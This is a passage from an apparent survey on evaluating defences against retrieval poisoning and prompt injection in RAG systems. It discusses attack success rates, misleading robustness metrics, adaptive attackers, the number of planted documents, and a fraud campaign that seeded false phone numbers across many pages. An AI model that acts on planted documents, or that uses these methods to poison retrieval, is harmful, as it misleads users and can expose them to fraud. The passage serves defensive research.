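In another prompt-injection test, Chen and colleagues replaced half of the contradiction model's outputs with random ones. With the malicious document ranked first, accuracy fell only from 69% to 64%, and the attack success rate rose from 11% to 18%. The protection may therefore come more from answering document by document than from judging contradictions precisely.

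### How to judge a defence

A system can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still fail to answer most questions correctly. In Tan and colleagues' tests with Mistral, InstructRAG reduced ASR on Natural Questions from 46% to 13%, but accuracy under attack stayed at 26%, the same as with no defence. About 61% of its replies were neither correct nor the attacker's answer. These may include both refusals and other wrong answers, which a test should count separately. Some attacks plant a document to make the system refuse, and in those cases a refusal means the attack succeeded.

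RAD can also be misleading, because a defence can raise it by making the system answer fewer questions correctly when there is no attack. Suppose an undefended system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and keeps 420 of those answers under attack, for a RAD of 70. With a defence, it answers 400 correctly and keeps 380, for a RAD of 95. Unless the attack also turns some wrong answers into right ones, the defended system gives fewer right answers under attack. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring both versions on the 600 questions the undefended system got right, and by publishing clean accuracy and ASR next to the result.

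The attack should also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. Bin Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge. At the first, the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. At the second, the attacker knows its design but not its settings. At the third, the attacker also knows which second model sorts the documents, and at the fourth, the attacker knows every threshold and what the checking model has learned. They tested only the first two levels. The rise from 3% to 32% came from knowing the design alone, so the two untested levels could be worse.

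Clean test questions should include some whose answers have recently changed. A defence that favours the majority answer will discard two pages with a new figure if eight others still give the old one. TRIS and RADAR both make some allowance for updates, but a question set with fixed answers won't show whether these allowances work.

Tests also need to vary the number of planted documents. Filters that look for clusters seem more effective than they are in tests with five or ten copies, as do GRADA and the voting methods in tests with only one. Zhu and colleagues varied the number from none to nine out of ten. Shen and colleagues found that their sampling method still did fairly well with 40% of the documents corrupted, although they had first removed irrelevant documents from the test and attacked only the lowest ranks.

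Results for the same defence can vary widely between studies. Three studies tested RobustRAG's keyword method against PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 11% and an accuracy of 62.5% with GPT-3.5, while Tan and colleagues measured 24% and 56% with Mistral. Bin Munir and colleagues measured 1% and 5% with GPT-3.5, but they used a simplified way of extracting keywords and a strict setting, and they base no claim on the result.

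GRADA, the voting methods and the proofs all depend on planted documents being a minority of what the system retrieves. Shen and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for web search because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. It may well hold for popular questions, but the fraudsters in the Dark Sourcery campaign put the same false phone numbers on many pages. If most retrieved pages carry the fraudsters' number, a majority vote will return it, and a filter based on agreement may remove the company's own page as an outlier.
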